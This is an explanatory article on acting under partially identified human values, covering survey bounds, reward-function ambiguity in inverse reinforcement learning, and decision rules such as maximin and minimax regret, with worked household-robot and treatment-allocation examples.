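# Acting safely when human values are only partially identified

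## What it means for values to be partially identified

A machine that acts for people has to infer what they want from indirect evidence, such as what they do, which of two outcomes they prefer, or what instructions they write. Several quite different accounts of a person's values usually fit this evidence, and in many cases they would still fit no matter how much more of it the machine collected. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow an unknown quantity to a set of possibilities but not to a single one. They developed their methods for working with such sets largely on surveys and comparisons of medical treatments. Machine learning researchers now apply the same ideas to human values, where the machine often has to act while the set is still large.

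Suppose a household robot has watched a woman walk straight from her study door to the window several hundred times. Today she has asked it to bring her tea along the same route, but a large sheet of drawings lies across the floor. She has never had to walk over or around anything like it. The robot's observations are equally consistent with her not minding a wheel mark on the paper and with her minding very much because the drawings took her a month.

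Some of the robot's ignorance comes from having too few recordings. It may be unsure how fast she walks or how often she stops on the way, and it could learn both from another hundred crossings of the bare floor, but it would still learn nothing about the drawings. Econometricians call the first problem statistical inference, or estimation, and the second identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that the researcher already knows the complete probability distribution of the observations, as if from an infinite sample, and asking what remains unknown. Whatever remains is an identification problem, and only a different kind of data or a further assumption can reduce it.

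Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has worked on such problems since the 1980s, and one of them closely resembles the robot's. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) considered a researcher who fits a model to data and then uses it to predict what happens in conditions the data never covered. More observations of the same kind will expose the model's errors within the conditions already covered, but not its errors outside them. Two researchers whose models agree on everything observed can therefore disagree indefinitely about the rest. Similarly, the robot may have an excellent model of how the woman crosses a bare floor, but the model's accuracy there is no evidence about the drawings.

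### A survey with missing answers

The gap is simplest to calculate in a survey. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether they favour a policy, and 80 answer, 60 of them yes. The share of the whole group that favours the policy is 60% if the 20 people who didn't answer all oppose it, and 80% if they all support it. The answers alone narrow the share to between 60% and 80%, but no further.

The general formula splits the share into a part that the pollster can observe and a part that the pollster cannot:

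share in favour = (share among those who answer × response rate) + (share among the silent × non-response rate)

In this poll, the overall share of yes is 0.75 × 0.8 plus an unknown fraction of 0.2. That fraction can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the interval runs from 60% to 80%, and its width equals the non-response rate. If the pollster asks 100,000 people and 60,000 say yes, 20,000 say no and 20,000 don't answer, the interval is the same. The bigger sample reduces sampling error, so the pollster can be surer of where the two ends lie in the wider population, but it doesn't bring them closer together.

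An assumption about the silent people does bring them closer.

| Assumption about the 20 who did not answer | Share of all 100 in favour |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 80% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them are in favour | 66% to 74% |
| Their support is within 10 points of the 75% among those who answered | 73% to 77% |
| Their support is the same as among those who answered | 75% |

Polls usually report the last line, which relies on the assumption that whether people answer is unrelated to their opinion. This assumption, called "missing at random", reduces an interval to a single number without any additional answers.

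At the response rates real polls get, estimates depend almost entirely on what is assumed about the people who don't respond. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, for which callers tried more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Using the same answers but allowing nonrespondents to hold any preference, Dominitz and Manski estimated his support at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Even an unlimited sample at the same response rate would not reduce that margin. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents favoured Trump cut the margin to 19.7 points. Assuming instead that their support for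 him was zero to ten points lower than the respondents' cut it to 5.1 points and moved the central estimate to 49.5%.

Manski calls the drawback of such narrowing the law of decreasing credibility. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) quotes his statement of it from a 2003 book: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." This is more of a warning than a law, because it provides no scale for measuring credibility and no rule for choosing which line of the table the pollster should report. Manski advises starting from the top line, which everyone can accept whatever they believe about the people who did not respond, and then showing how much each further assumption narrows the range.

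An old objection to this advice is that the resulting errors are too large to be useful. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of missing answers in 1954, but Cochran later played it down for this reason. A margin of 49.3 points makes the objection understandable, but the width of the interval is still informative because it measures how much of the reported precision came from the assumption. The harder problem is deciding how to act when the interval is that wide.

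### From answers to values

Choices, which economists often describe as revealing preferences, reveal them only in part, much as surveys do. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, observed that a choice shows only that the person ranks the chosen option at least as high as each of the others on offer. It does not show how the person ranks the rejected options against each other, and it gives no direct information about options that were never on offer.

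To state this for behaviour that unfolds over time, researchers use a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone acting step by step. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. ("Markov" means that earlier history doesn't change these probabilities.) A reward function gives each state or action a number for how much the person values it, and a discount rate usually makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, possibly at random. An optimal policy collects the most reward on average over time.

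The smallest useful example has two states, a desk and a window in the woman's study. Each minute she stays where she is or moves to the other place, and she receives the reward of the place where she ends up, $r_D$ for the desk or $r_W$ for the window, both between 0 and 1. The robot sees that she always goes to the window and stays there. To learn about the rewards, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption linking a person's reward function to what the person does. The simplest is that she acts optimally. Her behaviour then implies only that $r_W \geq r_D$. The pairs $(r_D, r_W) = (0, 1)$ and $(0.9, 1)$ both fit. So does $(0.5, 0.5)$, because someone indifferent between the two places might happen to sit by the window every time.

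The pairs that satisfy the inequality form the feasible set, which is the set of reward functions consistent with the data and the assumptions. It corresponds to the pollster's interval from 60% to 80%, and econometricians would call it the identified set. Here it fills half of the square of possible pairs, and watching her for another year would not shrink it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that, in general, even exact knowledge of a person's policy does not single out the reward function, because many others would make the same policy optimal.

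The behavioural model serves the same purpose as the pollster's assumption about silent voters. Suppose the robot instead saw the woman choose the window three times out of four. If she acts optimally, she must be indifferent, so the two rewards are equal. A common alternative is a noisy model, in which people usually pick the better option but err more often when the options are close in value. Here, this model sets the odds of choosing the window at $e^{\beta(r_W - r_D)}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she values more. Odds of three to one then mean that the window is worth about $1.1/\beta$ more than the desk, which is 0.55 if $\beta$ is 2 and 0.22 if $\beta$ is 5. Each assumption reduces the feasible set from an area to a line, but the lines differ. The recordings are consistent with each assumption, so the law of decreasing credibility applies to claims about her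 mind as it did to claims about silent voters.

A different kind of evidence can resolve ambiguity that more of the same evidence cannot. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an example close to the robot's. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from behaviour.) An observer watches an agent in a maze take the shortest path to a square marked x from every starting point. The agent would take the same paths whether it valued only x or also placed a lower value on another square, y. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that it does value y, and a further layout shows that it settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental because new environments can remove it. They contrast it with representational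 ambiguity, which remains in every environment because adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, never changes the agent's choices.

How precisely values can be identified depends on the kind of evidence as well as the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a small test environment to compare the sets of reward functions that remain consistent with different forms of human feedback. When feedback is scarce, demonstrations of good behaviour shrink the set more than comparisons between pairs of behaviours, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and presses of an emergency stop, so a method's early progress may not show how far it can eventually narrow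 the set.

### Harmless, or paralysing

Most methods for learning rewards keep only one member of the feasible set. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the usual algorithm picks that member arbitrarily and then acts as though it were the true reward, without estimating the damage if it is not. The alternative is to keep every candidate and look for an action that does acceptably under all of them. There are two opposite expectations about how well this will work.

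The missing information may be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that ambiguity about the reward function does no damage if every candidate leads to the same outcome in the use at hand. Suppose the robot in the two-place study only has to put the woman's chair by the desk or by the window. The window is a good choice under every pair with $r_W \geq r_D$, so the robot can act well without knowing anything more about the two values. The condition fails if heating the window seat lowers the reward there by 0.3 a minute, in the same units. The woman should then still sit by the window if it is worth 0.55 more to her than the desk, but not if it is worth only 0.22 more.

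Even when different candidate values favor different actions, another action may be acceptable under all of them. If there is a clear strip of floor between the drawings and the wall, the robot can go around them in three extra seconds. That is a trivial loss if the woman doesn't care about the drawings, and it saves a month of her work if she does. The robot therefore has little need to find out what the drawings are worth to her.

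An agent that must act acceptably under every candidate reward function may be left with nothing worthwhile that it is allowed to do. The woman has never walked along the strip by the wall either. Under some of the reward functions that fit the recordings, wheels on that strip are worse than wheels on the drawings, and under others the worst outcome is that her tea never arrives. Manski (1999) proved something similar in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems* for a planner who assigns medical treatments. The planner has complete data on past patients' treatments and outcomes, but makes no assumption about why each patient received their treatment. For any two treatments, either could then be the better one, and the planner cannot eliminate any rule for assigning them.

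Manski denied that the planner should therefore be "paralyzed". The planner can still use a reasonable rule such as maximin, which picks the option with the highest worst-case value, or minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. But the planner can no longer claim that the choice is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli caution that even the option with the smallest worst-case loss can still have a worst-case loss too large to accept, in which case the agent needs more evidence or has to settle for a weaker guarantee.

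In the study, the robot can bring the woman her tea if it may assume that she values a stretch of bare floor the same wherever it lies. This modest assumption rules out the candidates for her values that penalize the strip by the wall. The recordings cannot confirm the assumption, since she has only ever walked in a straight line.

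## Which reward functions fit the data

The robot can treat both its recordings of the woman and its assumption about bare floor as constraints that a candidate reward function has to satisfy. Lazzati and Metelli write out the constraint for each common kind of evidence. In their notation, $J^\pi(r)$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average if $r$ is the true reward function, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest average total that any policy could collect. $G(\omega; r)$ is the total reward along one trajectory $\omega$, a particular sequence of states and actions. The person's policy is $\pi_E$.

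| Evidence and assumption | Feasible set |
|---|---|
| The person acts optimally | $\{r : J^{\pi_E}(r) = J^*(r)\}$ |
| The person falls short of the optimum by at most $t$ | $\{r : J^{\pi_E}(r) \geq J^*(r) - t\}$ |
| The person acts noisily, with reliability $\beta$ | $\{r : \pi_E \text{ maximises } J^\pi(r) + H(\pi)/\beta\}$ |
| The person ranks $\omega_2$ at least as high as $\omega_1$ | $\{r : G(\omega_1; r) \leq G(\omega_2; r)\}$ |
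| The person picks $\omega_1$ over $\omega_2$ a fraction $q$ of the time | $\{r : q = e^{\beta G(\omega_1; r)} / (e^{\beta G(\omega_1; r)} + e^{\beta G(\omega_2; r)})\}$ |

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are, so the noisy model describes someone who gives up a little reward for variety. (Lazzati and Metelli set $\beta$ to 1 in the last line.)

In the two-place study, suppose each visit lasts ten minutes and the woman spends all ten at the window. Assuming she acts optimally gave $r_W \geq r_D$, which holds for half of the square of possible pairs. If she may fall short of the optimum by up to 1 in total, the condition weakens to $r_W \geq r_D - 0.1$, which holds for about 60% of the square. If she may fall short by 10, every pair fits, because that is the largest possible shortfall in a ten-minute visit. The constraint with $t$ doesn't require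 us to explain why she errs, whereas the noisy model specifies the whole pattern of her errors and so leaves only a line of pairs.

A comparison adds a different constraint. Suppose time outside the study is worth zero to the woman, and she says she would rather spend two minutes at the desk than one minute at the window before leaving. Then $2r_D \geq r_W$, which on its own leaves three quarters of the square. A reward function that fits both her behaviour and her answer must lie in both sets, so the robot takes their intersection, $r_D \leq r_W \leq 2r_D$, a wedge covering one quarter of the square.

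Noisy evidence can shrink the intersection to a point. Suppose she instead goes to the window three times out of four, and picks the two minutes at the desk 38% of the time when the robot asks. For a given $\beta$, each frequency restricts $(r_D, r_W)$ to a line. The two lines cross at $(0.30, 0.85)$ if $\beta$ is 2 and at $(0.12, 0.34)$ if $\beta$ is 5, so the accuracy of the single answer depends on the assumed $\beta$. One false constraint can also remove the true reward function from the intersection, and no later evidence will bring it back.

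Adding evidence often still leaves a wide range of reward functions that fit. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person, Alice, who drives along a short road and values three kinds of object on it at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. They generated one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, all consistent with those values. They then asked how much more Alice would value always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39, but the reward functions that fitted all six pieces of evidence gave values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence did not determine which policy she would prefer.

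### Changes that leave the evidence the same

Some differences between reward functions never show up in a given kind of evidence. Amin and Singh called two of these, positive rescaling and added constants, representational ambiguity. Rescaling changes neither optimal behaviour nor comparisons of trajectories, so $(0.6, 0.9)$ and $(0.2, 0.3)$ both fit in the wedge above. Noisy choices reveal the scale, but only to an observer who already knows $\beta$.

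An added constant is undetectable only if the process never ends, so that every policy collects the same extra amount. If trajectories can differ in length, the constant affects how they compare. Adding 0.1 per minute to the reward at both places in the study adds 0.2 to two minutes at the desk but only 0.1 to one minute at the window, so the woman's answer about those two options gives information about the constant.

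Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It moves reward between earlier and later steps. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, for each state $s$, and change the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, so that a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. The bonus for entering a state exactly offsets the charge for leaving it one step later. Over a long trajectory everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the value of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount. They also point out that adding a constant $c$ is the special case in which every state has the potential $c/(\gamma - 1)$.

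A three-state example shows the cancellation in numbers. The woman starts at the study door and can walk to the window either directly or by way of the desk. The episode ends when she reaches the window. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let her true rewards be 1 for reaching the desk and 4 for reaching the window from either place. The route by the desk is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$ and the direct route is worth 4, so she goes by the desk.

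If the desk has a potential of −10 and the other two states have a potential of zero, the reward for going from the door to the desk becomes $1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8$, and the reward for going from the desk to the window becomes $4 + 10 = 14$. The route by the desk is still worth $-8 + 0.9 \times 14 = 4.6$. Taken literally, these rewards describe someone who hates arriving at her desk and loves leaving it, but she would walk exactly as the real woman does.

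### The logarithm of the policy

An even stranger candidate is the logarithm of the observed policy, which can be estimated by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this reward function fits the behaviour if the person follows the noisy model, also called softmax. They set $\beta$ to 1, because behaviour alone cannot separate it from the scale of the rewards.

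With $\beta$ at 1, a noisy version of the woman takes the desk route about 65% of the time, since the odds are $e^{4.6 - 4}$ to one. The logarithms of her two probabilities at the door are −0.44 and −1.04. At the desk she has only one option, with probability 1 and logarithm 0. Suppose these logarithms were her rewards. In the noisy model, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of $e$ raised to the value of each action. If all later states have value 0, that sum is the sum of her probabilities, which is 1, so the current state also has value 0. Every state therefore has value 0, her choice depends only on the immediate rewards, and raising $e$ to each reward gives back the probabilities the robot observed.

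| | True rewards | Shaped rewards | Logarithm of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door to desk | 1 | −8 | −0.44 |
| Desk to window | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Door to window | 4 | 4 | −1.04 |
| Lead of the desk route if $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lead of the desk route if $\gamma = 0.8$ | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

At the original discount rate, the desk route comes out ahead by 0.6 under all three reward functions. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this agreement holds generally, because the logarithm of the policy differs from the true reward function only by potential shaping. An analyst can use that logarithm to calculate how much better one policy is than another by the person's own standards, and to predict what the same person would do, and how well they would fare, after losing some of their options.

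The logarithm of the policy, used as a reward function, describes someone who doesn't care about the future and prefers the actions she takes more often. It fits her behaviour perfectly whatever her actual reasons are, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a learning algorithm has found someone's values. To single out one reward function, economists usually add a normalisation, such as assuming that one reference action is worth zero in every state. That may be reasonable if the reference action is to walk away.

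### When the ambiguity does no harm

None of this matters if every candidate leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues turn that condition into a test with two functions. Let $f(R)$ be the unlimited data that a person with reward function $R$ would generate, and let $g(R)$ be the result that the user wants to compute, such as the set of optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

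$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

To apply the test, one has to know which changes leave each kind of data the same, and Skalse and colleagues work these out.

| Unlimited data | Changes that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state, with ties showing up as mixed choices | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy behaviour, $\beta$ known | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same |
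| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least rescaling, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and any change to steps that are out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, $\beta$ known | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and any change to steps that are out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories, $\beta$ known | Only changes to impossible steps |

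Choices between trajectories reveal more about a person's reward function when the person sometimes makes mistakes. Error-free choices show only which of two trajectories is better, but if the person errs more often when the two are close in value, the error rate also shows how much better it is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on unlimited data and on the errors having exactly the assumed form, which real errors rarely do.

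If the robot only needs an optimal policy for the environment in which it collected the data, most of these sources pass the test. Error-free comparisons can fail it when chance is involved. Suppose the woman ranks tea above no tea, and no tea above tea spilled on her drawings, and the robot has a 10% chance of spilling. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 0 and −1, bringing the tea is worth 0.8 on average. If they are worth 1, 0 and −20, bringing it is worth −1.1 on average, and the robot should stay where it is. Both sets of values give the same ranking, so she would also have to say whether she would accept a 10% risk of a spill, which is a comparison between lotteries rather than outcomes.

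Optimal behaviour is enough to identify the best policy but little else. If the woman also has a sofa and always sits by the window, the robot learns nothing about whether she prefers the sofa to the desk, which it will need to know when the window seat is being repainted. If her choices were noisy, she would have tried all three seats, giving the robot some evidence about how she ranks the other two.

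Whether the ambiguity passes even the narrower test depends on how the woman handles ties. If she always sits by the window, the feasible set under plain optimality includes the indifferent pair $(0.5, 0.5)$. A robot that adopted this candidate could put her chair by the desk, which would be a bad mistake if the truth is $(0, 1)$. The ambiguity therefore fails the test, although the window is a safe choice for a robot that considers the whole set. Passing requires not only that a safe action exists but that a robot could adopt any member of the set without risking such a mistake.

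Lazzati and Metelli have two other objections to the condition. It is hard to verify except in simple cases, and it gives only a yes-or-no answer. It doesn't distinguish a set that fails because two candidates differ by a trivial amount from one that fails disastrously, so they measure the size of the possible loss instead.

Two sources can pass together where one fails, but only if each reveals something the other leaves hidden. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave much the same things hidden within a single environment. They expect to learn more by watching people in several environments, as Amin and Singh did with their maze.

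### Moving to a different environment

The last line of the table for the three-state chain shows how a harmless ambiguity becomes harmful. If the robot plans with a discount rate of 0.8 instead of 0.9, stopping at the desk is still better under the true rewards, but the direct route is better by 0.8 under the shaped rewards. A smaller change in the discount rate can also reverse the choice if the potential is larger. At 0.89, a potential of −100 on the desk is enough.

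Changes in dynamics, meaning the probabilities of where each action leads, cause the same problem. The doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), which shares its title with the paper with Abate, gives an example on a square grid. During training the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to move right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three landings on the right and −1 for each on the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right, 3 for up and to the right, and 1 for down and to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Moving right earns 1 on average under both, so both produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the agent lands exactly where it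 aims, moving right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

The change in the floor can be small. Suppose a step has two possible landings, equally likely in training. Rewards of 1 and 1 average 1, and so do rewards of −99 and 101. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the first pair still averages 1 but the second averages −1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new probabilities differ from the old, for any chosen average reward, some candidate fits the training data perfectly and gives the action that average. Skalse and Abate measure disagreement on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to a maximum of 1. They show that after any change in dynamics, even in a single state, the feasible set contains two candidates whose disagreement is arbitrarily close to 1.

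These worst-case results establish which reward functions the data permit. Nobody expects a woman to value one patch of floor at −99 and the patch beside it at 101, but the recordings are consistent with those values, and ruling them out requires an assumption about people.

The most natural assumption is that rewards depend only on the state and the chosen action, not on where the step lands. This rules out moving reward between landings, but reward functions that fit the same data can still rank actions differently when the dynamics change. Suppose the rewards in the chain are attached to the woman's decision to head for the desk, and that on a new carpet she overshoots one time in ten and ends up at the window. Under the true rewards, heading for the desk is then worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 4 = 4.24$, which is still more than the direct route's 4. Under the shaped rewards it is worth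 only $-8 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 14 = 3.34$, so the direct route looks better. Van der Laan and colleagues give the same warning about the logarithm of the policy, which supports reliable comparisons only under the original dynamics and discount rate.

A stronger assumption, that reaching the window is worth the same amount, $w$, wherever the woman comes from, rules out both the shaped rewards and the logarithm of the policy. If she is noisy with $\beta$ at 1, the remaining candidates form a line on which reaching the desk is worth $0.6 + 0.1w$. At a discount rate of 0.8, these candidates still differ on which route is better for her, but only if $w$ might be more than 6. If the robot can safely assume that $w$ is less than 6, it can tell which route is better without knowing what either place is worth.

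### Same behaviour, different values

A person can also learn something while the environment stays the same. Suppose two fully rational sisters use the study. The elder knows that she values rest and finished work equally. The younger thinks that only one of them matters, and that each is equally likely to be the one. An hour at the window scores 1 for rest and 0.2 for work, and an hour at the desk scores 0 for rest and 0.8 for work. Both sisters average the two scores, get 0.6 for the window and 0.4 for the desk, and sit by the window.

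As long as the robot knows no more about the question than the younger sister does, it can serve both sisters by maximising the same average. If it later learns that work is what matters, it should move the younger sister's chair to the desk and leave the elder's where it is. But it can't tell from its recordings which sister is which, even though neither has made a mistake.

One objection is that the younger sister has a reason to investigate, perhaps by reading philosophy or asking a friend, and the elder does not, so a patient observer would see them behave differently. This is right when the younger sister can find out more and the robot can watch her do it. On questions that nobody around her can answer, both sisters behave the same way, so watching them doesn't help. The robot could also tell the younger sister what it has learned and see whether her behavior changes, which works if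 she responds sensibly to the information.

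## Rules for choosing without a single objective

People often have to act before anyone can collect the evidence that would separate the remaining candidates, so they need a rule for choosing when the best option depends on something they don't know. Statisticians and economists have worked on such rules since the 1930s, mainly for planners who choose medical treatments or public policies. They call each possible truth a state of nature, and the full list the state space. When the unknown is a person's values, the state space is the feasible set of reward functions. The state space includes only possibilities the planner has thought of, so no rule that relies on it protects against the others.

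Write $w(c, s)$ for the welfare that option $c$ produces in state $s$. Option $d$ dominates option $c$ if

$$w(d, s) \geq w(c, s) \text{ for every } s, \text{ and } w(d, s) > w(c, s) \text{ for at least one } s.$$

Manski (2019) writes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that the advice to avoid dominated options is almost universally accepted. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, gave the same advice for procedures that turn data into decisions, and called dominated procedures inadmissible.

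Discarding dominated options usually rules out very little. Suppose an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one works for somewhere between 30% and 90%. Giving the new treatment to 41% of patients is better than giving it to 40% if the new treatment is superior, and worse if it is inferior. The same is true of any two shares, so no share dominates another and every option from 0% to 100% remains.

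The planner could pick one state, such as the best estimate, and act as though it were true. Manski calls this as-if optimisation and would judge it by how well the resulting choices turn out in every state the planner considers possible. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, he extends the criticism to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits. He knows of no argument that choosing theories this way leads to good decisions, and a planner doesn't have to accept any one theory to act.

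### Averages, worst cases and regret

Four rules make use of the whole list.

| Rule | What the planner solves |
|---|---|
| Expected value under a prior $\pi$ | $\max_c \int w(c, s)\, d\pi(s)$ |
| Maximin | $\max_c \min_s w(c, s)$ |
| Minimax regret | $\min_c \max_s \left[\max_d w(d, s) - w(c, s)\right]$ |
| Maxmin expected utility over a set of priors $\Pi$ | $\max_c \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \int w(c, s)\, d\pi(s)$ |

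A prior expresses the planner's beliefs as a probability distribution over the states. Maximising expected value dates from the 1700s, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known foundation in 1954. He listed conditions that a consistent person's choices might satisfy, and proved that they hold exactly when the person chooses as if maximising expected utility under some prior.

Maximin and minimax regret are for planners who have no prior they believe in. Wald built much of his theory around the worst case, and Savage proposed minimax regret in a 1951 article on that theory. The regret of option $c$ in state $s$ is how far it falls short of the best option for that state. Minimax regret compares options by their largest regret, while maximin compares them by their worst result. The two rules agree if the best achievable welfare is the same in every state, but otherwise they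 often differ.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the last rule in 1989. It suits a planner who can narrow the prior down to a set but not to a single one. The rule reduces to ordinary expected value when the set contains one prior and to maximin when it contains every possible prior.

### A known treatment and an unknown one

The two treatments show how far apart these rules can be. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, studied a planner who has to allocate a large population between a familiar treatment and an innovation. The planner can't tell the patients apart, and one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's health. If a share $\delta$ of patients gets the new treatment and it works at rate $\beta$, the overall success rate is

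$$0.5(1 - \delta) + \beta\delta.$$

If a planner gives any positive share $\delta$ of people the new treatment, the worst case is $\beta = 0.3$, where the overall success rate is $0.5 - 0.2\delta$. A maximin planner therefore keeps everyone on the old treatment. If the new treatment would have worked for 90% of people, the regret is 0.4.

A planner who treats every rate between 0.3 and 0.9 as equally likely (a uniform prior) expects the new treatment to work 60% of the time and gives it to everyone. The largest possible regret is then 0.2, which occurs if the true rate is 0.3.

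To find the minimax-regret share, call the known rate $K$ and the bounds on the unknown rate $L$ and $U$. If the new treatment is better, each patient left on the old one loses at most $U - K$, so regret can reach $(1 - \delta)(U - K)$. If the new treatment is worse, each patient who gets it loses at most $K - L$, so regret can reach $\delta(K - L)$. Raising $\delta$ lowers the first amount and raises the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal:

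$$(1 - \delta)(U - K) = \delta(K - L) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = \frac{U - K}{U - L}.$$

Here, $\delta$ is $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds, and the largest regret is 0.133 whichever treatment is better.

| Planner's rule | Share on the new treatment | Success rate if $\beta = 0.3$ | Success rate if $\beta = 0.9$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Uniform prior | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
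| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

A planner who gives every patient the same treatment treats them all correctly in some states of the world and all wrongly in others. Like an investor who diversifies, a planner who splits patients between treatments accepts that some will be treated wrongly in order to limit how many.

The planner with a prior has no reason to split as long as each additional success counts the same. They would give everyone the new treatment if its expected success rate were 0.501, and no one if it were 0.499. The planner may have a reason to split if a fall in the success rate matters more to them than an equal rise. Manski's *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* derives the minimax-regret share for a planner who values the logarithm of the success rate. With the numbers above, that share is 53%. Such a planner might also split under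 a prior, but would still give everyone the new treatment under the uniform prior.

Splitting also produces evidence that can improve later choices. Manski's 2009 paper gives the example of a school district where students complete 2.7 grades of high school on average, and a summer preparatory programme with an unknown effect. Average completion with the programme could be between 0 and 4 grades, so the formula assigns $(4 - 2.7)/4$, or 32.5%, of students to it. A year later, 90% of those students have completed their first grade. Average completion must then be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group of students rises to 40%. As more results come in, it rises to 50%, then 70%, and finally 100% when the average turns out to be 3.1. Each group gets the allocation that minimises its own largest regret, so no group makes a sacrifice for later ones. A maximin planner would have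 put nobody in the programme and never found out that it worked. *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* counts this lost knowledge as a general disadvantage of deferring to existing policies.

### When there is only one choice to make

Much of this advantage disappears when the planner can't divide the decision. Manski imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, with two proposed treatments. One works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives each treatment to half the population will save exactly half. If it gives everyone the same treatment, it will save everyone or no one. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. But a single patient can't divide the decision this way and has to choose one treatment.

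A patient choosing between the old and new treatments in the worked example is in a similar position. The largest regret is 0.4 with the old treatment and 0.2 with the new one, so the new one is the minimax-regret choice. In general, the new treatment has the smaller largest regret if $U - K > K - L$, that is, if the midpoint of the interval is above $K$. In *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, Zhang, Luo and He (2026) derive a midpoint rule of this kind for policies that must either treat a person or not. The patient makes the same choice as someone with a uniform prior and faces the same largest regret, 0.2 instead of 0.133.

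The patient could roll a die and take the new treatment on any number from one to four. The formula treats giving a treatment to two thirds of patients the same as giving it to one patient with probability two thirds, so the largest regret falls back to 0.133 on average over rolls. But the patient rolls only once, and a five or six means taking the old treatment, where the possible regret is 0.4, twice what it would have been without the die. A doctor who faces hundreds of unrelated choices can expect good and bad rolls to offset each other. In a single irreversible choice, there are no later rolls to offset a bad one, and whatever the patient learns from the result comes too late to use.

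Some decisions can't be divided even though they seem to be. Governments could impose different carbon rules on different firms, but Manski points out that emissions anywhere affect the whole planet's climate. The planner can still compare policies by their largest regret, as Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio did for climate policy in 2021. They treated each of several credible climate models as possibly correct instead of averaging their forecasts.

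Splitting can also cost too much. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, Manski (2008) makes an exception to his general result when running both policies involves large fixed costs.

### Where each rule is vulnerable

Critics of maximin say it is too pessimistic. If an old treatment is known to have a success rate of 0.5, a maximin planner adopts a new one only if its lowest possible success rate is above 0.5, in which case dominance is already enough to justify the choice. Raising the new treatment's highest possible success rate from 0.9 to 1 makes no difference. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe the central complaint as maximin's exclusive focus on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. John Milnor proposed axioms in 1954 that lead to maximin, but Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms do so only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If some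 states are worse than all the others whatever the planner does, the axioms also permit a rule that leaves those states out.

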